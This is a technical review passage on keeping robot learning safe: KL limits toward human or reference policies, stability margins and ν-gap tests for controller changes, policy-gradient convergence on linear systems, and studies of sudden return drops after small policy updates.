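### Staying near a human operator

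A reference policy can also come from people. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of robot arm while an operator stood ready to take over. People do some parts of a task consistently and others clumsily, so the method fits a Gaussian policy to the operator's actions and keeps the robot's policy close to it only where the operator is consistent.

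The derivation starts with a limit D on the KL divergence between the robot's policy and the human's in every state. Let the robot's commands have mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, and the human's μ_h and σ_h, in each of d dimensions. With the robot's policy first, the divergence is

D_KL = ½ [ ‖μ_r − μ_h‖² / σ_h² + c ]

where c = d(σ_r²/σ_h² − 1 + log(σ_h²/σ_r²)). The term c accounts for the difference in spread and is zero when the spreads are equal. Rearranging gives a limit on the distance between mean actions:

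‖μ_r − μ_h‖ ≤ σ_h √(2D − c)

When the spreads are equal, this is the elbow formula with the human's policy in place of the old one. Since c varies between states, Zhao and colleagues replace it with its largest value, c_max. Keeping the means within σ_h√(2D − c_max) of each other then guarantees the KL limit. They state the converse, that the KL limit guarantees this distance limit, but that does not follow. The implication that does hold is the more useful one for safety.

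The version that ran on the robots is much looser. It allows a squared distance of 6σ_h + 0.1, where each of six movement commands ranges from −1 to 1. If both standard deviations are 0.05, the means can be 0.63 apart, which is a KL divergence of 80. The algorithm gradually raises the penalty on distance in states where this limit is exceeded. Elsewhere, the penalty fades and the robot can improve on the human.

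This worked well for learning. In the hardest of eight tasks, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, the robot reached a 100% success rate after an hour. A method that only imitated the operator fell to 40% as it was trained on more flawed corrections. In another task, the team moved a bin while the robot was reaching to close the bin's lid. The robot still succeeded in 93% of trials, compared with 7% for the imitation method.

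Zhao and colleagues introduced the constraint partly to prevent unsafe behaviour, but they measured success, speed and how often the operator took over, not damage. When they removed the pull towards the human on the bin task, the robot took about 13 minutes longer to learn but reached similar performance. For safety, they confined the arm's hand to a small box of space, measuring 7 by 11 by 13 centimetres for inserting a USB plug. Their guidelines told operators not to intervene the first time a robot strayed badly and to let it explore until the trial ended, which was reasonable only because the box limited where it could go.

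### Fine-tuning large robot models

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Retraining one can easily spoil skills that took a lot of data to learn, so several methods keep the new policy close to the original. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the direct approach, which adds to PPO's loss the average KL divergence from the frozen original. The original comes first in that divergence, as in TRPO, so rare new actions incur little penalty.

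Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, used a related penalty on real robots. They froze the large model and trained a small network to adjust its motions, ten commands at a time. The small network minimises

−Q + β‖a − ã‖²

where ã is the sequence of commands that the large model proposes, a is the adjusted sequence, and Q is the expected return. For Gaussians with equal spread, this is much the same as a KL penalty, in different units.

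The robots learned to drive screws, fasten zip ties and plug in chargers and Ethernet cables, using 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice data per task. Success on a difficult screw task rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, removing the reference penalty reduced performance more than removing any other part of the method. This is good evidence that a reference penalty helps a real robot learn. But the comparison measured successful insertions per ten minutes, not contact forces or broken connectors.

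The penalty also allowed new behaviour. The original model often touched the port, backed off and tried again. After training, the robot pushed the connector in with one fluid motion, and if that failed it kept pressing and wiggled the connector, which no human demonstrator had done. The new behaviour is faster, but an engineer who had checked the original model's contact forces would have to check them again. Another method, which could choose only among motions that the frozen model might generate, was about as reliable on this task but gained much less speed.

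Xu and colleagues restricted the learned adjustments to the hardest part of each task, which typically lasted 5 to 20 seconds, and an operator could take over at any time. As with the KUKA arm, the reference penalty was one of several protections.

### A humanoid's gait

*Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Gu, 2026) shows most clearly that a pull towards a reference can be too weak or too strong. The robot was Digit, a humanoid with a hand-designed walking controller. That controller assumes the body stays at a constant height, which is nearly true on flat ground but false on slopes. Gu trained a network to imitate the controller, then improved the network with PPO in simulation.

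Without a pull towards the old controller, the policy forgot its gait. It swung its feet inward and narrowed its stance, which helped it follow sideways commands in the training simulator but made the legs more likely to collide. Gu therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the network's action and the old controller's, with a weight of

w = 5 exp(−v²/0.0159)

where v is the vertical speed of the robot's centre of mass. The weight is 5 when the body moves level, 2.7 at 0.1 metres per second and 0.4 at 0.2. The policy thus stays close to the old controller where that controller's assumption holds, and is nearly free where it fails.

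In the table, the ramp results come from a second, more accurate simulator, and the other results from the real robot.

| Controller | Speed error on a 14° ramp | Top speed | Success on a slippery board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 34.4% | 0.5 m/s | 0% |
| Learned, no pull | 30.7% | Over 1.0 m/s, but unsafe | 40% |
| Learned, constant pull | 28.7% | 1.1 m/s | 0% |
| Learned, variable pull | 18.9% | 1.5 m/s | 100% |

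On a board covered with poppy seeds or olive oil, the policy with the constant pull failed every time, as the old controller did, because staying close to that controller preserved its inability to handle slipping. The policy with no pull did better on the board, but it behaved so unsafely indoors that Gu left it out of the outdoor tests. The policy with the variable pull succeeded in all five trials on the board and also crossed slopes, uneven ground and sand.

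There were only five trials, and it isn't certain why the policy succeeded on the board. Gu acknowledges that vertical speed can't show whether a foot is slipping, so the weight was not designed for this case. Perhaps the policy learned corrective steps on rough simulated ground, where the pull was weak, and used them on the board. All the updates took place in simulation, so the experiment shows how a reference affects the finished policy but not whether it protects a robot during learning.

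### When the reference is no longer safe

The slippery board illustrates a general objection to reference policies. A policy that was safe when engineers tested it may not be safe after a joint wears out, the floor gets wet or the robot picks up a heavier load. Suppose a change in friction moves the elbow's safe torque 2σ away from the reference. A step limit only delays the policy in reaching the new torque, but a bound of D = 0.5 on the distance from the reference prevents it from getting there.

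Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a review of robots that improve themselves. They point out that restoring an earlier policy can't repair a mechanical fault or bring back the old friction. They read the KUKA results as evidence of controlled average costs and reduced forgetting only under the tested conditions. They recommend measuring costs under both the old and the current conditions, including during the trials the robot runs while it adapts, before anyone relies on such results again.

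They also warn that risk accumulates over updates, much as distance does. Boole's inequality applies to rounds of training as well as to the time steps of a trial. If each of the KUKA's 40 rounds carried a 1% risk, the bound on the total risk would be 40%. Keeping the total below 1% would require a risk below 0.025% per round, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 12,000 rounds without a violation. The bound is also valid only if each round's risk estimate accounts for earlier changes, so estimates from an outdated model of the robot can't be used.

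One reply is to train the reference policy for a wide range of conditions, as Josifovski and colleagues did by varying noise, stiffness and damping. A worn joint may then still be within the range the policy has learned to handle. But they acknowledge that their method assumes conditions stay within that range and can't detect when they don't.

A better reply is to let evidence of harm override the reference. On the KUKA, the safety cost moved the policy away from a reference that hit joint limits, although the penalty for leaving the reference slowed the change. Gu's variable weight similarly weakens the pull toward the old controller where that controller's model is wrong. Both methods need a signal that responds to the problem. A safety cost for joint limits won't detect a slippery floor, and neither will a weight based on vertical speed if the body stays level.

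More generally, Zhou and colleagues suggest recording the assumptions behind each safety test and repeating only the tests that a change has invalidated. They say physical exploration has to stop if the remaining evidence no longer supports any safe trial. An engineer could also replace the reference with a newer policy that has passed the tests under current conditions, but the policy could then drift again, in larger steps. With D = 0.5, ten replacements could move the mean torque 10σ from its original value, though there would be a full safety check after each σ instead of a few trials after each 0.14σ.

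## Safe controller changes: when a small change keeps a feedback loop stable

Engineers who design controllers by hand also replace them with improved versions, often while the machine is running. They have worked out how large a change can safely be, which depends on how close the current feedback loop is to instability. The KL limits in the earlier sections don't measure that closeness.

In a feedback loop, the controller reads the machine's state and issues a command, the command changes the state, and the controller reads it again. The loop is stable if disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. A balancing robot that overcorrects more with each sway has an unstable loop, even if each correction looks reasonable on its own.

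### A loop with one adjustable number

Let x be a robot's deviation from its target, such as the tilt of its body. Left alone, the deviation grows by 20% at every time step. The policy pushes back in proportion to the deviation and adds exploration noise ε with standard deviation σ:

next x = 1.2x + u, where u = −kx + ε

The gain k sets how hard the policy pushes. Substituting u gives

next x = px + ε, where p = 1.2 − k

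Engineers call p the pole of the loop. Deviations die out if p is between −1 and 1, so the gain k must be between 0.2 and 2.2. After one step, half of any deviation is left with k = 0.7, and 95% is left with k = 0.25. Below 0.2, the policy pushes too weakly to stop deviations from growing.

Suppose an update changes the gain by Δk. In state x the mean command moves by xΔk, so the KL divergence there is (xΔk)²/2σ². At each step the loop keeps a share p² of the state's variance and the noise adds σ², so in the long run the variance settles at σ²/(1−p²). Averaged over visited states, the divergence is therefore

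D_KL = (Δk)² / 2(1−p²)

The noise level cancels out because stronger noise makes a change in the commands harder to detect, but also drives the robot into larger deviations, where the change is bigger.

With a step limit δ, one update can move the pole p by at most √(2δ(1−p²)). The table shows the worst case for δ = 0.01.

| Pole before the update | Largest change | Worst pole afterwards | Growth in the state's variance |
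|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.62 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 0.085 | 0.885 | 1.7 times |
| 0.95 | 0.044 | 0.994 | 8.4 times |
| 0.994 | 0.015 | 1.009 | unlimited |

The limit becomes stricter near the edge of stability, because the state varies more there and the same change in gain produces more divergence. But when the distance to the edge shrinks by a factor of 100, the largest permitted step shrinks only by a factor of about 10. Once p exceeds (1−2δ)/(1+2δ), which is about 0.96 for δ = 0.01, that step is longer than the remaining distance, and a single update can destabilise the loop. Starting from a pole of 0.5, six of the largest permitted updates toward the edge are enough to destabilise it.

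When the pole is just above 1, the loop diverges slowly. With a pole of 1.009, a deviation doubles about every 74 steps, or 1.5 seconds at fifty steps a second, so a person or a monitoring program might stop the robot in time. But an update can be dangerous even if the loop stays stable. The update that moves the pole from 0.95 to 0.994 makes typical deviations almost three times as large, which could be enough to reach a joint limit or tip the robot over.

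Learning will not necessarily push the pole that way. If the reward penalises deviation and effort equally, the best gain is about 0.79, and an update based on exact gradients would move a weak gain away from the edge. But an update estimated from a small batch of noisy data can go in the wrong direction, and TRPO takes a full-length step however weak the evidence is. Weak feedback can also earn the best reward. With a discount factor as low as 0.8 and a reward that penalises effort far more than deviation, the best gain leaves the pole at about 1.04, which is the kind of instability Kober and colleagues warn about.

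A limit that includes the state distribution, as in REPS, would rule out the dangerous update. Moving the pole from 0.95 to 0.994 changes the state distribution by a divergence of about 2.6, far above a REPS limit of 0.01, which in this loop lets the state's variance grow by at most about a fifth per update. The algorithm would still have to predict the new distribution from old data, which is hardest when a small error in the predicted pole greatly changes the variance.

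### Measuring the distance to instability

The gain margin and the delay margin are among the most common measures of how much change a feedback loop can tolerate. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) uses both to tune learned controllers. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the feedback can change before the loop becomes unstable. At k = 0.7, the gain can fall by a factor of 3.5 or rise by a factor of 3.1. The delay margin is how late the sensor readings can arrive before the loop becomes unstable. The same loop stays stable when they are one step late, but not two. An engineer can test a delay on the machine itself by starting near the balance point, running the controller on delayed readings and watching whether the state settles.

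Each of these margins covers only one kind of change. A more general stability margin comes from the control theorist Glenn Vinnicombe, and *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller* (Codrons, Anderson and Gevers, 2002) gives simple formulas for it. It depends on how strongly the machine's motion and the commands respond when a small oscillation is added to the sensor reading, the motor command or both. The margin is one divided by the largest amplification at any frequency. It is always below 1 and is defined as 0 for an unstable loop. At k = 0.7 the largest amplification is 2.5 times, so the margin is 0.40. At k = 0.25 it is 21 times, and the margin is only 0.048.

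The ν-gap ("nu-gap") measures the distance between two controllers on the same scale. For two fixed gains it is

gap = |k₁ − k₂| / (√(1+k₁²) × √(1+k₂²))

Many controllers respond differently to slow and fast signals, so the engineer computes this distance at each frequency and takes the largest value as the gap. The gap is always between 0 and 1. Raising a gain from 0 to 1 gives a gap of 0.71, while raising it from 10 to 20 gives only 0.05.

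Under Vinnicombe's theorem, a new controller keeps the machine stable if the current one does and the gap between them is smaller than the current loop's margin. The new loop's margin is at least the old margin minus the gap. The theorem also has a technical condition on how many times a curve built from the two controllers circles the origin. Any two positive gains meet this condition.

In the example, the margin at k = 0.7 is 0.40, and the gap between k = 0.7 and k = 0.2 is also 0.40. The test therefore allows the gain to fall to just above 0.2, the value at which the loop becomes unstable. It restricts increases more than necessary, allowing gains only up to 1.64 although the loop is stable up to 2.2. If the starting gain is k = 0.25, the test allows only gains between 0.2 and 0.30.

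The largest update that a KL limit of 0.01 allows is 22% of the margin at k = 0.7, 88% at k = 0.25, and 2.6 times the margin at k = 0.206, where the pole is 0.994.

The slides *Iterative modeling & control design* apply the theorem to a method much like a policy gradient. In iterative feedback tuning, engineers estimate from the machine's own data how performance depends on each controller setting, then move the settings in the direction of improvement. The slides warn that "we need to look at more than the performance alone" and plot the stability margin alongside it. They also give a slightly sharper bound:

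arcsin(new margin) ≥ arcsin(old margin) − arcsin(gap)

For the largest permitted update from k = 0.7, the bound gives a new margin of at least 0.32, and the actual margin is 0.32.

### When the machine is known only roughly

The margin depends on the machine as well as the controller, and engineers rarely know the machine exactly. This is a particular problem in adaptive control, where software adjusts the controller while the machine runs. In *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, Anderson and Gevers (1998) list three difficulties. Models of a machine are almost never exact. Engineers can't tell in advance whether an unknown machine can achieve the performance they want. And the loop may become unstable for a while, or produce extremely large signals, before the software settles on a good controller. Anderson and Gevers propose limiting the size of each adjustment, as measured by the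 ν-gap.

Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson (2006), in *A model reference approach to safe controller changes in iterative identification*, turned the proposal into a procedure. They start from a common practice of recording data while the current controller runs, fitting a model to the data, designing a better controller for the model and installing it. The new controller may destabilise the machine even if it works perfectly on the model.

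But the model was only compared with the machine under the old controller. Data from a gentle controller, for instance, are little help in predicting how an arm flexes under fast, forceful commands. An earlier paper by the same team, *Safe adaptive controller changes based on reference model adjustments*, points out that the model and the machine can behave alike with the controller connected and quite differently without it.

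Choosing the optimal controller doesn't solve this. A 1978 result cited in the 2006 paper shows that a standard kind of optimal controller, which minimises an expected quadratic cost, can have an arbitrarily small stability margin. A policy that maximises expected return can therefore be just as fragile.

The team's rule reserves part of the margin for the model's error:

largest safe gap = (tolerated loss − model error) × margin

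The margin here is the model's margin with the current controller. The model error is a bound, expressed as a share of that margin, on how much the modelled loop's responses differ from the real loop's. The engineer chooses the tolerated loss, the share of the margin that the change may use up. The rule applies at every frequency, and the new controller must also stabilise the model.

In their simulated example, Lecchini and colleagues tolerated a 70% loss of margin. For the loop with k = 0.7 and an assumed model error of 20%, this allows a gap of 0.20. The gain could then fall to 0.43 instead of 0.2, and the real loop would keep a margin of at least 0.12. If the model error were 70% or more, the rule would allow no change at all. A badly designed controller leaves less room for change, because its margin is small and the same absolute error takes up more of it.

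Often the controller the engineer wants differs too much from the current one to install safely in one step. The engineer then targets a mixture of the current loop's behaviour and the desired behaviour, chosen so that the change is safe. The engineer can repeat this with the same model until the safety condition allows no further change, then collect new data and fit a new model. This resembles a trust region, but the stability margin and the quality of the model determine the size of each step.

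Lecchini and colleagues also derive conditions under which each change brings the real loop, not just the modelled one, closer to the desired behaviour. They can guarantee this only while the loop's distance from that behaviour is larger than the model error. Once the loop is closer than that, they can improve only the worst case.

Codrons and colleagues show that some common methods of fitting the model always produce one that is unstable with the current controller, even though the real machine is stable with it. This can happen, for example, when the controller would be unstable by itself. Such a model has a margin of zero, so the rule can't justify any change to the controller.

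Some robots vary at random, perhaps because they pick up different loads. According to *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (Renganathan, 2025), no firm guarantee is possible when the uncertainty is random. The paper instead treats the gap between the model and the real machine as random and bounds the probability that it exceeds a given threshold. So far the method has been demonstrated only in numerical simulations.

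### Testing a new controller before it runs

Engineers can also check a new controller without fitting a model. In *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data*, Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues (2009) devised tests that use only data recorded under the old controller. They were concerned that many adaptive methods don't rule out connecting a destabilising controller. They note that one such method has no general limit on how long that controller might stay connected.

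The simpler test adds a constant nudge to the command and waits for the machine to settle. In the loop with k = 0.7, a nudge of 1 moves the state to 2 and the command to −0.4. To test a new gain of 0.1, the engineer works out what nudge would produce the same state and command under that gain:

−0.4 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.2

This has the opposite sign to the real nudge, so the new loop would be unstable, with a pole of 1.1. A gain of 0.4 gives +0.4 and passes, and its loop is stable. A gain of 2.3 gives +4.2 and also passes, but its pole of −1.1 makes the state swing from side to side in growing swings. The test can therefore rule out a controller, but passing it doesn't guarantee stability.

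The more thorough test uses oscillating nudges and compares their timing, or phase, with that of the nudges calculated for the new controller. If the total change in this phase difference between the lowest and highest frequencies is zero, the new loop is stable. The engineer doesn't need to measure every frequency, because above some frequency the two controllers differ too little in their effect on the machine to change the result.

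That point depends on the size of the change. At fifty steps a second, the same reasoning gives these figures for the example loop, starting from k = 0.7:

| New gain | Change in gain | Frequencies to measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | none | stable |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | up to 3.8 Hz | unstable |
| 1.7 | 1.0 | up to 10.5 Hz | stable |
| 2.3 | 1.6 | all, up to 25 Hz | unstable |

A small change is therefore easier to check. The first row needs no measurement only because the engineer already knows that the old loop's pole is 0.5. For an unfamiliar machine, Dehghani and colleagues suggest roughly estimating how quickly the current loop responds, then measuring somewhat further than that estimate requires.

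The tests were demonstrated on two simulated machines. On one, the test using constant nudges correctly rejected a controller that would have been unstable. On the other, the new controller passed that test, and the phase test then showed that it was stable. That conclusion would have held even with errors of about 40% in the measured amplitude and 30 degrees in phase.

These tests are much safer than Zhao, Li and Wen's check on TRPO's updates because they never run the new controller on the machine. However, the tests in the 2009 paper are for linear controllers and machines, whose responses are proportional to their inputs. The team say they have extended the tests to nonlinear systems in separate work.

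### Policy gradients on linear systems

For linear machines, there is also a proof that a policy gradient can learn without ever destabilising the loop. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied machines with any number of states and motors:

next x = Ax + Bu, where u = −Kx

Here A, B and K are matrices. The cost adds up the squared deviations and squared commands, weighted by two more matrices, Q and R, over an endless trial from a random starting state. If the first controller is stable and the steps are small enough, every update provably lowers the cost until the controller is as close to the best possible as the engineer wants.

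A rising cost is a sign that the loop is nearing instability, because the cost becomes infinite at the stability limit. In the example loop without exploration noise, with equal weights and a starting state of typical size 1, the cost is 2.0 at k = 0.7, 10.9 at k = 0.25 and about 90 at k = 0.206.

The permitted step depends on this cost. For the natural gradient, the safe learning rate is

1 / (‖R‖ + ‖B‖²C₀/μ)

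where C₀ is the starting controller's cost, μ measures how widely the starting states vary and the double bars measure the size of a matrix. A controller that starts near instability has a high cost and therefore needs a lower learning rate.

Fazel and colleagues also prove that every controller within a certain distance of a stable one is stable:

‖K′ − K‖ ≤ qμ / [4C‖B‖(‖A − BK‖ + 1)]

Here C is the current controller's cost and q is the smallest weight on the deviations. The next table compares this distance with the largest change that a KL limit of 0.01 allows in the example.

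| Gain | Actual distance to the edge | Distance proved safe | Change allowed by the KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.084 | 0.122 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| 0.206 | 0.006 | 0.0014 | 0.015 |

The proved distance is four to six times smaller than the actual distance, but unlike the KL-limited change, it shrinks roughly in proportion to the actual distance.

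Much larger changes can be safe if they go in the right direction. Fazel and colleagues show that a full step of the Gauss–Newton method, which takes the curvature of the cost into account, never destabilises a stable loop when the calculations are exact. From k = 0.25, the classical form of this step, known as policy iteration, raises the gain to 1.10 and lowers the pole from 0.95 to 0.10, making the loop far more stable. The KL divergence of this step is 3.7, which is 370 times the limit of 0.01. Under that limit, the policy would need seven updates to reach the best gain of 0.79, and the loop would stay close to instability for the first few. From the same starting gain, an update in the wrong direction with a KL divergence of only 0.01 almost destabilises the loop.

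With several states, moving toward a good controller can make the machine unstable. Fazel and colleagues give an example with three states and two controllers, each of which brings the machine to rest within three time steps. The average of the two controllers is unstable and lets some deviations grow by a factor of 2.2 at every time step. Moving in a straight line from one controller to the other would therefore make the machine unstable along the way, however small each update was.

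On a real machine, the algorithm has to estimate the gradient. Fazel and colleagues do this by trying many slightly altered controllers and comparing their costs. The alterations are small enough that none more than doubles the cost. They prove that this method reaches a nearly optimal controller with high probability, and that the number of trials grows no faster than a polynomial in quantities such as the starting cost. The method must start from a stable controller, and they leave open how to guarantee robustness when the machine's model is unknown.

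*Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the result to machines that are almost linear. The algorithm must start from the best controller for the linear part, and the step size again has an upper bound. These conditions are reasonable for an arm moving slowly near a fixed pose, but less so for a robot that jumps.

### What a learned policy would need

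In the example loop, a single update can't cause instability if δ is below (1−p)/(2(1+p)), where p is the pole. This bound is 0.17 when the pole is 0.5 and 0.0025 when it is 0.99, so a fixed limit of 0.01 is about seventeen times stricter than necessary in the first case and four times too loose in the second. The safe step size depends on the remaining stability margin, but a fixed KL limit doesn't depend on that margin.

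A walking robot has no single pole to monitor. The stability of a nonlinear machine is generally local, so a margin measured near one posture may not apply in another, and it can also change with the load or the ground. To adjust the step limit to the margin, an engineer would have to estimate the margin repeatedly during training, under the conditions in which the robot works. Some nonlinear systems are also chaotic, which the next section covers.

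However well a change is measured, proving stability also requires the margin of the particular controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) reports ν-gap values between models of a machine, but says that these show only how far apart the models are. A KL divergence between policies likewise shows only how far apart the policies are, and no theorem like Vinnicombe's relates it to a margin.

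Engineers can instead watch for instability while the robot is moving. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) describes training on a real hydraulic actuator, where exploratory commands could temporarily destabilise the loop. It uses a safety filter based on contraction, meaning that motions starting close together converge exponentially. When the filter detects that the loop is about to lose stability, it changes the command just enough to keep the loop stable. It can therefore correct a dangerous command whether exploration noise or a bad update caused it.

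## Simulated robots and games in which small updates caused large losses

In the linear loop above, an update with a KL divergence of 0.01 can destabilise a controller with little stability margin. Nobody can calculate the margin of a trained neural network as exactly, so researchers have made small changes to trained policies in simulation and measured how much the return fell.

### Cliffs along the gradient

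In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) studied 27 standard tasks, including pole balancing, simulated walking robots and Atari video games. They trained policies with PPO and saved copies at regular intervals. For each copy, they estimated the policy gradient from a million time steps, moved the weights further and further in that direction, and measured the reward at each distance.

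The gradient should point towards higher reward, but in some plots the reward rose only briefly before dropping sharply. The team called a drop a cliff if it cut the reward by at least half within a distance of 0.04 and was large compared with the range of rewards in the whole plot. They found occasional cliffs in almost every task, though they don't give a count. The most extreme ones were in easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

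A distance of 0.04 spread over a network with 5,000 weights is only about 0.0006 per weight, roughly what two gradient steps produce at a common learning rate of 0.0003. One PPO update can include 320 gradient steps, although they don't all point the same way.

The team then resumed training from 12 policies next to cliffs and 12 others. They compared PPO with A2C, a policy gradient method that doesn't limit how much the policy changes. The table shows the average change in reward after a few gradient steps, for the larger of two batch sizes.

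| Learning rate | A2C, next to a cliff | A2C, elsewhere | PPO, next to a cliff | PPO, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | −0.5% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.4% |
| 0.0001 | −7.0% | +4.4% | −0.2% | −0.1% |
| 0.01 | −3.9% | +2.9% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| 0.5 | −3.6% | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.3% |

With both batch sizes, A2C lost reward next to cliffs at every learning rate, so the cliffs are real and can harm training. A popular explanation for PPO's success is that it avoids such drops. Sullivan and colleagues trace this explanation to a 2018 blog post, and their results fit it, but PPO also gained almost nothing away from the cliffs. It may have avoided the drops only because its policy hardly changed. It's odd that PPO changed so little at a learning rate of 0.5, because clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of an update.

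The team call the comparison preliminary and say it doesn't identify which part of PPO made the difference. They also deliberately chose some poorly tuned settings so that the steps would be long enough to reach the cliffs. The results therefore don't show how often a well-tuned method would step off a cliff.

### A thousand versions of the next update

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how often a single ordinary update goes wrong. They collected 600 policies for simulated robots from training runs with PPO, TD3 and SAC; the last two make frequent small updates from stored experience. For each policy, they computed 1,000 versions of the next update, each from a different batch of data. They ran every updated policy for 1,000 time steps without exploration noise. The physics and the starting position were always the same, so any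 difference in return came from the update.

For the most fragile policies, up to about 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. Other policies with the same average return almost never failed, so average return alone cannot identify the fragile ones. For example, one simulated hopper had a fast, curved gait that was prone to failure after an update, while another earned a similar return with a slower, upright gait and was very stable.

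The failures were sudden. In each of several pairs of updated policies, the good and the bad policy collected reward at almost exactly the same rate for most of the trial, until the bad one made a misstep. The two-legged walker then fell, which ended the trial, while the "half-cheetah", a two-legged runner, got stuck and sometimes recovered. This is strong evidence against the third step of the argument for small policy changes, that a robot under a similar policy will move in nearly the same way.

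There may be a path from one policy to a better one that avoids large losses, but training won't necessarily follow it. When Rahn and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line between two policies from the same run, the return almost never collapsed along the line, even when the policies were 100,000 updates apart. It collapsed far more often between policies from different runs. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related pattern in policies that switch to a new task. With two versions of SAC, performance on the old task dropped sharply during training but stayed high along the straight line between saved policies. With two other algorithms, there were pronounced drops along the straight line too.

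The training method also affects how much change a policy can withstand. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares PPO with evolution strategies, which learn by trying many randomly altered copies of a policy. On simple control and grid-world tasks, policies trained with evolution strategies typically tolerated random weight changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did before failing, depending on the definition of failure. This is probably because evolution strategies favor policies whose altered copies also do well.

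### Testing an update before keeping it

Rahn and colleagues also tried rejecting bad updates. Their procedure computes an update with TD3, then simulates many possible next updates from the resulting policy and averages the worst returns. If this average is too far below the same average for the policy before the update, the procedure discards the update. It therefore checks both how well the new policy performs and whether it would still perform well after another update. After 40 gradient steps, the procedure had reduced the share of failing updates more than ordinary TD3 training had.

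On a real robot, the test would be slow, and as risky as Zhao, Li and Wen's check on TRPO's updates. If 1% of updates cause a fall, about 300 trial runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing one. At 1,000 steps per run and 50 steps a second, that is 100 minutes of motion to check a single update. The test makes sense in a simulator, provided that the simulated robot falls in the same situations as the real one.

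*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) tested rejection with PPO and compared it with a method that requires no extra trial runs. In the second method, the critic predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average, and the algorithm lowers the advantage of actions in states where that range includes extreme outcomes. The table shows the standard deviation of returns after one more update.

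| Simulated robot | PPO | PPO with rejection | PPO with penalty for extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 196 |
| Half-cheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |

Rejection reduced the spread by 12% to 20% on three robots but increased it by 40% on the half-cheetah. The penalty reduced it by about three quarters on the hopper and the walker, with similar average returns, but did even worse than rejection on the half-cheetah. Jabs and colleagues point out that ordinary PPO's critic was already fairly accurate on the half-cheetah. Lucky updates increase a standard deviation just as falls do, so these figures measure how predictable training is, which is only loosely related to damage.

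### When small differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, explain how return can become so sensitive to the policy. In chaotic motion, paths that start almost together separate exponentially. After t steps, a gap of size d has grown to about d × e^(λt), where λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so the gap's effect on the return at that step is roughly proportional to

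d × (γe^λ)ᵗ

If γe^λ is below 1, the effect fades over time, and a tiny change in the policy has a tiny effect on the return. If it is above 1, the effect grows until the paths are as far apart as the robot's range of motion allows. The return may then no longer vary smoothly with the policy. The condition for this is

λ > −log γ

With γ = 0.99, it holds if gaps grow by slightly more than 1% per time step. At fifty steps a second, such a gap takes about 1.4 seconds to double.

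In a simplified version of one of their examples, a robot balances perfectly, but any deviation grows by 10% per step until it reaches 1, when the robot is on the floor. The robot loses reward equal to its deviation at every step. An update then makes it start slightly off balance. The most it can lose is 100 with γ = 0.99 and 10 with γ = 0.9.

| Deviation after the update | Steps until the robot is on the floor | Loss with γ = 0.99 | Loss with γ = 0.9 |
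|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49 | 68 | 0.45 |
| 0.0001 | 97 | 42 | 0.0066 |
| 0.000001 | 145 | 26 | 0.00008 |

With γ = 0.99, an error of one part in a million still lowers the return by a quarter of its maximum, and making the error a hundred times smaller reduces this loss by less than half. With γ = 0.9, the condition doesn't hold, and the loss shrinks almost in proportion to the error. The robot hits the floor just as soon in both cases, but the lower discount factor makes the return smoother by giving the fall little weight.

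This example is unstable but not chaotic, and the robot would lose nothing if it started exactly in balance. In a chaotic system, nearly every path is this sensitive. Wang, Herbert and Gao proved that when the condition holds for a policy without noise, the change in return is at most proportional to the change in the weights raised to the power −log γ / λ. They estimated this power at 0.43 for a simulated two-link pendulum with γ = 0.9, so a step a hundred times smaller might reduce the change in return by only a factor of seven. A single pendulum, which isn't chaotic, had a smooth return. A hopper's return was smooth at γ = 0.8 and extremely jagged at 0.99.

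The proof only gives an upper limit on the change in return, so the return may still be smooth where the proof doesn't guarantee it. If trials have a fixed length and the physics is smooth, the return is smooth too, though it can be extremely steep. The experiments also used random policies. In a later paper, the same team found that the hopper's return became smooth around a policy that had learned to stand. Chaos therefore probably explains erratic early training better than it explains the stumbles of Rahn and colleagues' competent walkers, which one badly placed foot may be enough to cause.

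### What noise does to a cliff

*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) explains why policy gradients often work even when returns are jagged. Exploration noise makes the algorithm average over nearby actions, which smooths sharp changes in the return in the same way that heat spreading through a material evens out its temperature.

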